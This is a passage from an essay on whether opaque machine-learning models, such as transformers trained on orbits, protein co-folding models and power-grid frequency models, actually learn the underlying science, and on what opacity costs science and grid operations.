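In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict the next position of planets in simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets and a star of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses. The simulation followed Newton's laws but ignored the planets' tiny pull on one another. A transformer reads and predicts units called tokens, so the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a token. The network had 109 million weights and trained on 10 million sequences.

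The model predicted planets' positions very accurately in solar systems outside its training data. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To find out whether the network had learned more than orbits, Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe*. Many different functions fit any small set of data, and a learning algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics and gets a few measurements of an unfamiliar quantity will try to relate it to masses, positions and velocities. A network that has learned the mechanics should generalise in the same way. The probe works as follows:

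1. Specify the state, meaning the facts that determine what happens next. For planets these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the value to predict is a different simple function of the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new data.
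4. Give all the copies the same new orbits and record their outputs.
5. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar outputs and orbits in different states get different ones. The standard of comparison is an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

Many functions fit each copy's 100 examples, so no single copy can be judged right or wrong, but the pattern across all the copies is informative. The transformer did poorly by this measure, often giving similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in very similar states.

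The researchers also tested the force directly. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions of the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

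F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. When they gave a simple method the true state instead, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times, so the task was feasible.

Vafa and colleagues write that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas that symbolic regression found are good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it contains five laws of its own. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns its best formula even when the data don't follow one.

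### Learning enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues repeated the probe in two simpler worlds. In one, a walker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. The other was Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board. The networks trained only on lists of moves. Their top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

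In these worlds the probe gives two scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first measures whether inputs in the same state get the same output, and the second whether inputs in different states get different outputs. On the line, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer that had never trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on millions of games had not made the network any more likely to generalise according to the board.

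The transformer seems to have generalised partly according to which moves are legal. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the transformer was worse at telling such boards apart (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It had learned about as much of the board as it needed to make legal moves, which its original training had rewarded.

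One result in the same study is more favourable. The researchers fine-tuned networks to predict which colour had more tiles, which depends only on the board. The transformer already trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Training to predict moves had therefore given it a good deal of information about the board that was useful for another task, even though it failed the stricter test.

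### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure with planets on a few design choices. One is the use of bins, because nothing in the network indicates before training that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it has to learn this from data. They examined Vafa's trained network and found that it had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points. A network without accurate positions can't work out the distances it needs to work out gravity.

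They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves. This caused a different problem. To forecast many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs, so small errors accumulated until planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much better at recovering from such errors. With the right amount of noise, it beat the best version with bins at every training set size.

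But the network still hadn't arrived at Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues used a *linear probe*, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal values that matches some quantity, without changing the network. They scored the match with R², which is 1 for a perfect match. When the network could use the last 100 positions, the probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). They call this a Keplerian model. When they let the network use only the last two positions, the score for the force rose to 0.999 and the score for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. They call this a Newtonian model.

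They chose two positions because of how Newtonian mechanics works. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the star. A network given only two positions can easily learn the straight line, but predicting the bend correctly requires the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

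Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning test might destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal, because it changes the network's weights. When they repeated the planetary experiment, a linear probe on the unchanged network gave forces that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The same kind of probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the network's own processing contributed to the higher correlation. Even the best of these linear estimates was off by about 25% on average, which is far from an exact law.

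Internò and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, so fine-tuning did not require the network to preserve more general knowledge. This criticism is fair for the test on our solar system, which has one star, but less convincing for the symbolic regression, for which Vafa and colleagues sampled stars of many masses.

### Whether the replies answer the charge

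The replies refute the strong claim that an ordinary transformer can't acquire anything like Newton's force from orbits. They don't show that a network has found the law whenever it predicts well, and Liu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence against that inference. Their Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts than their Newtonian one, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who picked the network with the lowest error would therefore have picked one that hadn't learned the force law.

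The physicists also supplied part of the answer. They cut the network's memory to two positions because they knew what kind of equation governs planets, and they searched for the force because they knew there was one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't write out Newton's equations and that a linear probe requires people to know in advance what to look for. All their simulated stars also had the same mass, so the experiment didn't test whether the network would be right about a heavier star, which can be worked out from Newton's law but not from an ellipse alone.

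This help was modest, however. The assumption that the near future depends on the recent past is much weaker than an inverse-square law, and scientists studying an unfamiliar system could reasonably try it. They would then have several networks that all predicted well, but they wouldn't know the true force and so couldn't use it to choose among them.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what "learned" means. A linear probe can show that a network contains information about the force, but not that the network uses it. The inductive bias probe shows what a network does on a new task, but only after further training has changed the network. Finding that the information is present may be enough for a scientist who hopes to extract a law, but an engineer who needs the network to cope with new conditions has to know that the network uses it.

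### Asking for the law directly

Large language models (LLMs) can write down a law, so researchers don't have to search for it in the models' internal values. Because Newton's law appears many times in their training data, researchers usually test them in simulated worlds with different physics. For *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 such worlds, in which a model could release particles, observe their motion and then submit a formula and an explanation. The best of eleven models passed in about half the worlds, and the model with the most accurate formulas did not give the best explanations.

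Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, found a similar gap with real scientific data. When they compared pairs of models on the same problem, the formula that fitted the data better also satisfied more of the known scientific constraints only 53.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In one nuclear physics problem, the best-fitting model-generated formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues also invented variants of published laws and let the models query a simulator based on them. GPT-6 recovered 42% of these laws in full, more than any other model they tested.

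Models do worse when nobody tells them there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put twelve models in simulated rooms with altered physical laws, where, for example, two balls might rise when they came close together. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the altered law correctly and support it with experiments. GPT-6-Astra did this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. Claude Opus 5 also identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but never with adequate evidence.

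A large advantage of a written formula over a network that only predicts is that scientists can read and test the formula, even if they can't follow the model that wrote it, so a physicist can notice the false resonance peak and reject the formula.

### Proteins that should no longer bind

Orbits are convenient because a single short law describes them. In biology, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested models that predict how a protein and a ligand fit together. A ligand is a smaller molecule, such as a drug, that attaches to the protein at its binding site. AlphaFold 3, the best known of these models, places the ligand within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position in about 81% of cases on the PoseBusters benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

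Proteins are chains of amino acids, some of which hold the ligand in place through electrical attraction and other forces. Masters and colleagues altered the binding site and checked whether the predictions changed. They began with a protein called CDK2 and its ligand ATP, and made three versions of the protein by replacing the eleven amino acids nearest the ligand. In the first, they replaced all eleven with glycine, the smallest amino acid, to remove most of the attraction. In the second, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the site. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

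All four models kept ATP in the same position after the glycine change. After the other changes, some shifted it, but the models still favoured the original site, and several predictions contained physically impossible overlaps between atoms. The researchers then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. With each type of change, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. Even among predictions with confidence scores above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position after the sabotage.

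To check whether the ligands should have moved, Masters and colleagues ran physics simulations of CDK2. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the normal protein and 42% of the time after the glycine change, but never after either of the other two changes. Leaving ATP in place after the glycine change wasn't obviously wrong, so that test is weak evidence against the models. The main evidence against them comes from the other two tests.

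The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers added methyl groups to glucose, which make it harder for the sugar to bind to its protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the binding site. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but in their own simulation glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 probably moved the sugar out too early. Neither model's predictions seem to have matched the physics closely, although Masters and colleagues consider such predictions useful starting points for hypotheses.

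### Shortcuts and leaked answers

The protein models may have relied on a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts well in the training data but isn't what the model was meant to learn. Most of them look up related proteins in a database before making a prediction. Masters and colleagues think that changing a few of a protein's amino acids will very likely still bring up the same relatives, so the model gets nearly the same information and gives nearly the same answer. The rule "proteins in this family hold ATP here" works very well for natural proteins but fails when someone destroys the binding site.

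Shortcuts can be much cruder. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to walk. A network meant to detect pneumonia could score well by recognising images from that machine, but it would then do badly at a hospital that used the machine for everyone. An ordinary test set from the first hospital wouldn't expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too.

High scores can also come from *data leakage*, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data. This happens when the same example appears in both sets, but near-copies can have the same effect. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt et al., 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 protein–ligand structures published after the models' training data ended. Even so, for 75% of the ligands, the training data already contained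 a fairly similar ligand in a similar position in a similar binding site. The more similar the nearest training example was, the more often the models were right. In PoseBusters, the benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 scored so well, 87% of the structures had a similarly close match in the training data.

To test whether unfamiliar structures are simply harder to predict, Škrinjar and colleagues ran a conventional program that places ligands using physics, and gave it the correct shape of the protein. It did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar structures, so the physics of the unfamiliar ones was not unusually difficult. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training example, which came close to AlphaFold 3 on the most familiar structures when they judged only where the ligand ended up. More data has not yet solved the problem. Boltz-2, a newer model, was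 trained on over 25,000 additional structures but was not noticeably better than its predecessor on unfamiliar ones.

Leakage is a fault in the test and has little to do with opacity. Even the three-term demand equation would score too well if its builders tested it on near-copies of days they had used to fit it, and reading the equation wouldn't reveal this. Opacity does make shortcuts harder to find. A term for the portable machine would be visible in a readable pneumonia model, just as the weakness in a heatwave is visible in the demand equation. Finding a network's shortcut usually takes a test designed to make the network fail, such as filling a binding site with phenylalanine.

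## What science gains from opaque models, and what it may lose

A model that relies on a shortcut can still help scientists if their conclusions don't depend on the model being right. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) defends black boxes on these grounds. Philosophers of science have long separated the *context of discovery*, in which people arrive at ideas, from the *context of justification*, in which they show that the ideas are true. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene is a ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, whether or not the story is true.

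Duede thinks an opaque network can suggest a hypothesis as a daydream can, and can even do it better, because a network that predicts one thing from another more accurately than chance gives scientists a reason to look for a connection between the two. If they then establish the connection by other means, they don't need to know how the network worked. Duede agrees with the critics that opacity is a problem when the output is itself the finding, because the reasons for believing it may then lie inside the network, where nobody can assess them.

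### A theorem about knots

Duede's first case comes from mathematics. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and two loops count as the same knot if you can bend and stretch one into the other without breaking it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that bending and stretching don't change. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot in a certain curved geometry. Others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds might be connected, but had no definite conjecture to prove.

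In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, so some relationship had to exist. They then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error, and three stood out. From these three the mathematicians constructed a new quantity, the natural slope, and made a conjecture about how it relates to the signature. They found knots that broke the first version and revised it into a theorem. For some constant c, every knot K in a broad class called hyperbolic knots satisfies

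|2 × signature(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot and inj(K) roughly measures how narrow that space gets. Twice the signature must therefore be close to the slope unless the space is large or has a very narrow part. The mathematicians' proof of this doesn't use the network.

One could object that the network wasn't really opaque, since the researchers found out which inputs mattered. Duede replies that the inputs were never hidden, and that the researchers could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. This is a good reply about justification, but the mathematicians learned from the 78% score only that there was something to find. To make a conjecture, they needed to know what the predictions depended on, and trying combinations of inputs would just have been a slower way to learn it. They had to remove some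 of the network's opacity before they could make the discovery, though they didn't need to understand its weights.

### Aftershocks and a model with two numbers

Duede's second case is about earthquakes. Seismologists have good rules for how large aftershocks get and how quickly they die away, but find it harder to predict where they will happen. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues divided the surroundings of 199 earthquakes into about 131,000 cells and trained a network to predict which cells would have an aftershock. They scored it by its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random cell with an aftershock above a random cell without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Predictions from the standard theory, based on how an earthquake changes the forces that make nearby faults slip (Coulomb stress), scored 0.583, while the network scored 0.85.

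The researchers then compared the network's predictions with maps of known physical quantities. Three measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions, although none was an input or output of the network. Duede writes that geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant and presents the result as a new physical insight that an opaque model made possible.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, dispute this. They point out that members of the same team had ranked measures of stress in 2017, without deep learning, and that the same measures had already scored about 0.85. They also matched the network's score with a logistic regression on just one of these measures. The regression had two adjustable numbers, while the network had 13,451. They then left out stress altogether and used only the distance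 r from the ruptured fault and the average slip d, which is how far the two sides of the fault moved. With both in metres, their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

The formula reached an AUC of 0.86. If the fault slipped by one metre, a cell 10 km away gets a score of 0.71 and a cell 100 km away gets 0.19. Because the distance coefficient (2.32) is twice the size of the slip coefficient (1.16), a cell twice as far away gets the same score if the slip is four times as large. Anyone can work this out from the formula, but not from the network's weights. Neither model is much use for pinpointing aftershocks, however. For both, only 5.4% of the cells that scored above 0.5 had an aftershock.

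The standard theory may also have done badly because of an avoidable assumption. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suggests that DeVries and colleagues probably assumed that each earthquake relieved only part of the stress in its region. If they had assumed that it relieved all the stress, the theory would have predicted aftershocks on every side of the fault, which is roughly what seismologists see. Mignan calls this speculation.

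DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade defended the study in a letter answering another critic, writing that they had wanted some insight into aftershock patterns and had got it (quoted in Synced, 2019). But given the ranking from 2017, it is hard to credit the network with that insight. Duede's argument still holds, since everyone in this dispute could assess the stress measures without looking inside the network, but the study is a much weaker example of discovery than the one about knots. The main fault seems to have been in the testing, because a comparison with a two-number model would have shown at once how simple the pattern was. The network's opacity made that comparison more necessary, since nobody could see from its 13,451 weights that the pattern was simple.

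### What AlphaFold explains

AlphaFold is harder to fit into Duede's scheme because biologists often want its output for its own sake. A protein is a sequence of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from that sequence. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so a good prediction saves a lot of work. Biologists can use the predicted shape to choose which amino acid to alter in an experiment, or to look for a pocket where a drug might fit.

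People who study folding also want to know why the chain settles into one shape rather than another, which parts come together first, and why some proteins misfold. AlphaFold predicts the final shape, and even perfect predictions for every protein would not answer these questions. The shapes can help explain other things, though. If a protein really has the predicted pocket, that pocket may be part of the reason a drug works.

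Duede mentions protein folding only in a footnote, as an example of findings whose justification would lie inside a network. This seems too pessimistic. In a regular contest called CASP, organisers compare predictions with unpublished laboratory structures, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 did far better than its competitors. That is strong independent evidence for the method, and nobody had to understand the network to obtain it. Biologists can also measure any structure they doubt, but they often won't, since the prediction was meant to spare them the measurement. Their confidence then depends on AlphaFold's record with similar proteins, and the experiments with sabotaged binding sites suggest that this record may not extend to deliberately altered proteins.

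### What moves the frequency of a power grid

Feature attribution is another way to get insight from a trained model. Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2021) tried it on European power grids in *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI*. They say that black boxes impede scientific insight and pose security risks, but their experiments address only scientific insight.

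The current in a European grid alternates at about 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. The frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply and rises when they draw less. If it falls far enough, operators have to cut some customers off. In January 2019 a technical error coincided with a large but routine frequency swing in continental Europe, and the grid shed about 1.5 GW of demand.

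Many of the routine swings come from the electricity market. Demand changes smoothly, but companies used to trade most electricity in one-hour blocks, so many power stations changed their output abruptly at the start of each hour. Engineers had described this mechanism by 2009.

Kruse and colleagues used hourly data from 2015 to 2019 for continental Europe, the Nordic countries and Great Britain. Their 66 inputs included demand, prices, the output of each type of power station, forecast errors, and *ramps*, which are changes in demand or output from one hour to the next. The model predicted four measures of frequency, including the largest deviation in the hour and how fast the frequency changed when the hour began. It used gradient-boosted trees, which are like a random forest except that each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. The researchers used SHAP to divide each prediction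 among the inputs.

They compared the model with a simple forecast, the average for that hour of the day, and scored both by R², the share of the variation that a forecast explains. The model's R² was 3.2 times that of the simple forecast in continental Europe, 6.9 times in the Nordic grid and 14.7 times in Great Britain. Since R² can't exceed 1, the simple forecast must have explained less than 7% of the variation in Great Britain, which makes it a weak baseline there. The researchers also assigned data to the training and test sets at random, so neighbouring hours of the same evening could end up in different sets. This is a mild form of leakage and may have raised the scores.

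The main drivers differed between the grids. Changes in demand mattered most for the largest deviations in continental Europe, forecast errors mattered most in the Nordic grid, and wind and solar power were prominent in Britain. The most interesting result was that the effect of generation depended on how quickly each type of power station can change its output. When fast types, such as hydropower, increased their output, the model predicted a faster rise in frequency. Increases from slow types had the opposite effect. Hard coal counts as fast in continental Europe, because nuclear and lignite plants there are even slower, but it counts as slow in Britain, and its effect in the model was reversed between the two grids.

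British gas plants were an exception to the pattern, since they are fast but behaved like slow ones. Kruse and colleagues explain that these plants supply most of Britain's balancing reserve, so they increase output *because* the frequency is falling. The attribution looks the same whether a power station disturbs the frequency or responds to it. The researchers could tell the difference only because they knew the role gas plants play in Britain, and they say that SHAP values give no scientific insight without such knowledge.

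### How far later work confirms the findings

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems* (2022) tested SHAP on a problem where engineers already know the answer, namely how much the flow on each power line changes when a generator supplies more power. The known sensitivities could be derived from the SHAP values. This shows that SHAP can recover real physics from a model that has learned it, but it doesn't show that the frequency model had learned real physics.

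The study on frequency, like those on knots and aftershocks, worked from a model's inputs and outputs. The physicists who probed networks trained on planetary orbits did look inside, but they were searching for a force that they already knew. Looking inside is easier when builders have given some of a model's internal quantities a meaning in advance. Kruse, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-inspired machine learning for power grid frequency modelling*, did this by starting from an equation:

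inertia × rate of change of frequency = lasting imbalance + random fluctuations + response of the control system

A neural network then estimated the terms on the right for each 15-minute interval from 77 inputs. The researchers trained it on data up to 2018 and tested it on 2019, which avoids the problem of neighbouring hours. The network beat the daily average, and SHAP again identified ramps and forecast errors as the main causes of sudden imbalances.

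This model also provided a possible explanation for the old puzzle of why large frequency deviations are more common than a bell curve predicts. It reproduced the excess without unusually violent disturbances, using only bell-curve fluctuations but letting the conditions vary from one quarter of an hour to the next. Like Schelling's checkerboard, this shows a possible cause without proving that it is the real one. The equation also helped the researchers work out why the model did worse when the frequency was about to jump upwards. They had assumed that power stations change output exactly at the start of a trading period, but real ones begin a little earlier.

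However, the two studies share authors, an explanation method and most of their data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A change in the real grid provides a better test. On 1 October 2025, Europe's day-ahead electricity market replaced its hourly blocks with quarter-hourly ones. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. The time the continental grid spent at least 0.075 Hz above 50 Hz fell from 2.23 hours to 0.61, and the time at least that far below fell from 3.49 hours to 1.70. The summer of 2025, just before the reform, had been worse than usual, so a general improvement probably wasn't responsible. Still, a drop of similar size occurred between 2017 and 2018 without this reform.

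The result supports the idea that trading blocks cause frequency swings, but engineers had that idea long before anyone trained the model. It doesn't test the distinction between fast and slow power stations, which is the newer claim. One detail does fit the model. The reform hardly affected the measure of lasting imbalances, which Kruse and colleagues had attributed mainly to forecast errors in 2021, and changing the length of trading blocks shouldn't do much about those. (Witthaut is an author of both studies.)

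Pütz, Kruse and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Changes in Power Systems Explored with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, show how easily attributions can mislead people about causes. They trained models on the price of German reserve power before and after a change in auction rules. Lignite became less important in the models and gas more important. Over the same period, producer prices for gas fell by almost 22% while those for lignite rose by about 3%, so the SHAP values can't be used to tell whether the new rules or the fuel prices were responsible.

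### Checking an answer and understanding it

Mathematicians can sometimes settle such doubts completely. In July 2026 people working with the AI model Fable obtained a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps, rules that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map passes a certain test from calculus, another polynomial map can undo it. A single map that passes the test but sends two different points to the same place refutes the conjecture, because nothing can undo such a map. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that people can verify the counterexample very quickly and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. This is a clear example of Duede's distinction, because the result doesn't depend on how the model came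 up with the map. Tao's title suggests that mathematicians still had to work to understand the counterexample after they had checked it.

In September 2026 Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Making models less opaque wouldn't answer this complaint, because people can have a proof that anyone could read line by line and still never take the trouble to understand it.

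### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, have a similar worry about science in general. They describe three illusions:

- Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, for example because a model predicts it well.
- They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools.
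- They may think that a tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

Messeri and Crockett link the second and third illusions to what they call monocultures. Growing a single crop makes a farm more efficient, but one disease can ruin it. Similarly, when researchers in a field all use the same methods, they may produce more papers but be more likely to miss mistakes.

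The paper offers an argument rather than measurements, and its direct evidence comes mostly from psychology. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. People who search the internet for explanations also tend to overestimate what they know. These studies make the first illusion plausible, but they don't show how often working scientists have it.

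Messeri and Crockett think that less interpretable models make errors harder to trace, but they don't single out opacity, and they say that better technology can't cure the illusions. One of their examples is the rise of online studies in the social sciences. Because questionnaires are easy to put online, researchers began to rely more on what people said about themselves and less on observing behaviour. This narrowed the questions they asked, even though everyone can see how a questionnaire works.

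### Trends across millions of papers

Bibliometric studies look for patterns in large collections of publications, so they can show whether science is changing in the ways Messeri and Crockett fear. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) published one in *Nature*, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. According to *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026), the *Nature* study found that in the natural sciences AI increases the impact of individual scientists, reduces the need for younger researchers, and narrows research towards topics that already have plenty of data.

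This resembles the second illusion, or at least the conditions for it. But scientists who take up AI may differ from their colleagues in ambition, funding or field, and some of them would have done better without it. The drift towards topics with plenty of data also has an obvious explanation other than opacity, since machine learning needs data. A readable model that needed a million examples would draw scientists to the same topics.

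Méndez Isla and colleagues ask whether prediction methods are displacing inference methods, which are used to find out how variables are related. They searched titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning terms and found 4.9 million publications that used at least one. They labelled each term as inference, prediction or other. Linear and logistic regression count as inference, and neural networks as prediction.

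Logistic regression was the most common term over the whole period, appearing in 11% of these publications, compared with 4% for deep learning. But since about 2015 deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature in every domain, and the share of both kinds of regression has shrunk. The decline is especially clear in the health, life and social sciences, where researchers have traditionally wanted interpretable models. Méndez Isla and colleagues see two waves. From 2015 to 2021 scientists turned to deep networks that they trained themselves. Since 2022 the fastest growth has been in large language models such as ChatGPT, which scientists can only prompt because companies control the weights and training data.

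The labels are a weak point because they classify techniques, not how people use them. Mignan and Broccardo's aftershock formula would count as inference because it is a logistic regression, although it is meant for forecasting. The knot theory network would count as prediction, even though it helped mathematicians find a theorem. Researchers may also have stopped mentioning regression in their abstracts because it has become routine.

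A technique's share of machine learning papers can shrink without the technique being displaced. If papers using regression double while machine learning papers quadruple, regression loses half its share even if no researcher gives it up. Méndez Isla and colleagues try to deal with this by comparing each technique's growth with that of its domain, but the comparison, as they define it, still starts from the technique's share of machine learning papers. Suppose that in one year health science grows by 5%, its machine learning papers by 20% and its papers on logistic regression by 10%. Logistic regression has grown twice as fast as health science, but it would appear to be in decline because its share has fallen.

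Even a real displacement wouldn't show that scientists understand less, because this study didn't measure understanding. It also wouldn't show that opacity was the cause, because deep networks came with cheaper computing, large sets of images and plenty of funding, and the second wave added commercial secrecy. To isolate the effect of opacity, researchers would have to compare groups with similar data, money and questions, some using black boxes and others using interpretable models, and then test what each group could explain.

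## Operational failures that opacity hides or prolongs

The case against black boxes in critical infrastructure is about the days when a model's output is wrong.

### What the models do on a grid

Utilities have used machine learning to forecast demand for decades, and they now use it for planning and security too. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning, or how to connect new power stations and large customers to the grid. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which funds AI tools for running the grid, speeding up interconnection studies and supporting operators in real time.

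In most of these uses, the software only advises people. An interconnection study, for example, goes to planners. In other uses the software acts on its own, as when an intrusion detector blocks a suspicious network address without human approval. The boundary is blurry in practice, because an operator who approves the software's schedule every morning without changing it has more or less let the software act.

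### The argument from delay

A model may go wrong when conditions differ from those it was trained on. If nobody can understand how the model works, people will take longer to notice the error, find its cause and correct it. Delay is harmful on a power grid because supply has to match demand every second. A grid that relies on opaque models is therefore more exposed to serious failures than one with readable models.

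The argument here is that opacity makes a model's errors last longer, not that it causes them. An example of an opaque model failing is therefore not enough to support it. We also need to know how long people took to deal with the failure, and whether they would have been quicker with a readable model.

Automatic controls and reserves balance electricity supply and demand from one second to the next, and no engineer can diagnose any model that fast. The delays that matter are mostly measured in hours, because large power stations take hours to start.

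Paul, Vijayshankar and Macwan (2024), of the US Department of Energy's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, write in *Demystifying Cyberattacks* that trusting an opaque system "increases the risk of operational difficulties" and compromises security. They reason that an operator who gets an alarm without an explanation can't tell whether it is false, minor or severe, and so may ignore a real threat or overreact to a harmless event.

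This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. They took data from a laboratory simulation of solar equipment, corrupted it by changing values (for example, multiplying them by five) or deleting them, and trained boosted trees to spot the corruption. The model made only two mistakes in 1,452 test cases, so few that they warn the result may reflect overfitting or data leakage. About 94% of the test cases were attacks, whereas nearly all the data from a real plant would be normal. One line of ordinary code can also find deleted values without a model. They generated explanations for individual alarms, but no operators took part, so the experiment can't show that opacity slows anyone down.

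The Department of Energy's own 2024 assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure divides the risks into four categories:

- unintentional failures of AI
- adversarial attacks against AI
- hostile uses of AI
- compromise of the AI software supply chain

Opacity, if it matters, makes one of these four categories harder to deal with rather than adding a fifth. The operational argument is about the first.

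### A day colder than any in the training data

Suppose a country heats its homes with electricity, so each degree of cold adds 1 GW to demand. The coldest day in the training data was −8 °C, and demand that day was 60 GW, the highest on record. If the temperature then falls to −15 °C, seven degrees colder, true demand is 67 GW.

A random forest trained on these data will forecast about 60 GW. The number at the end of each path through a tree is the average demand on the training days that followed that path. No tree splits the data at a temperature below −8 °C, because no training day was colder than that. If the two days are otherwise alike, the new one therefore follows the same path as the old one through every tree and gets the same forecast. An average can't be higher than the largest number that goes into it, so this forest can never forecast more than 60 GW, however cold it gets.

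If the operators have scheduled 60 GW of generation and hold 3 GW in reserve, they can supply 63 GW. If demand reaches 67 GW, they are 4 GW short and will have to cut some people off unless they can import power or persuade large customers to use less.

A single small tree fails in the same way. Its coldest branch might read "below −7 °C, forecast 60 GW". But anyone who reads this in July can see that the tree gives the same forecast for −8 °C and −30 °C, and has months to do something about it. A straight-line equation would get the cold day right because it would keep adding 1 GW per degree. It would be wrong if most heaters were already running at full power by −10 °C and demand levelled off. Reading the equation shows that it assumes demand keeps rising at the same rate, but not whether that is true.

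An engineer can also find the forest's limit without looking inside the model, by entering −9 °C, −12 °C and −15 °C and seeing that the forecast hardly moves. This test takes a minute, but somebody has to think of doing it. Testing is harder with more inputs. Ten inputs with five values each have almost ten million combinations, and the forecast might go flat only in some of them, such as very cold holidays with no wind.

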